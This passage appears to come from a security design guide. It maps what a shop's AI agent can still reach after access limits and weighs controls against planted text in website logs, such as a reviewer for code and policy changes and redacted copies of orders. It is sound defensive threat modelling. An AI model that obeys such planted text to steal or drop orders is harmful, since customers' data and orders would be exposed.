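The shop can also let the agent clean up after itself by deleting functions in its own account. The table shows what the agent can still reach.

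| Target | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Payments | Propose new code for the nightly function |
| Access policies | Propose an edit |
| Orders | Read them, or take them off the queue before the shop processes them |
| Website logs | Read visitors' text, including planted text |
| Its own account | Create, change, trigger and delete functions, up to the quotas |
| Outside services | Send data to the model provider, and anywhere its functions can connect |
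| Backups and audit records | Nothing |

The security of payments and access policies now depends on the reviewer and on the pipeline that applies approved changes. The orders are more exposed because the agent can read or remove them without approval. Blocking outgoing connections from the agent's functions would make the orders harder to steal, but a faulty function could still lose them.

The shop could instead block the agent from the real queue and send the agent's account a copy of each order without the customer's name and address. Planted text could then not make the agent lose an order or reveal who placed it. But if the queue got stuck, the agent could only report the problem, and an employee would have to clear the queue.
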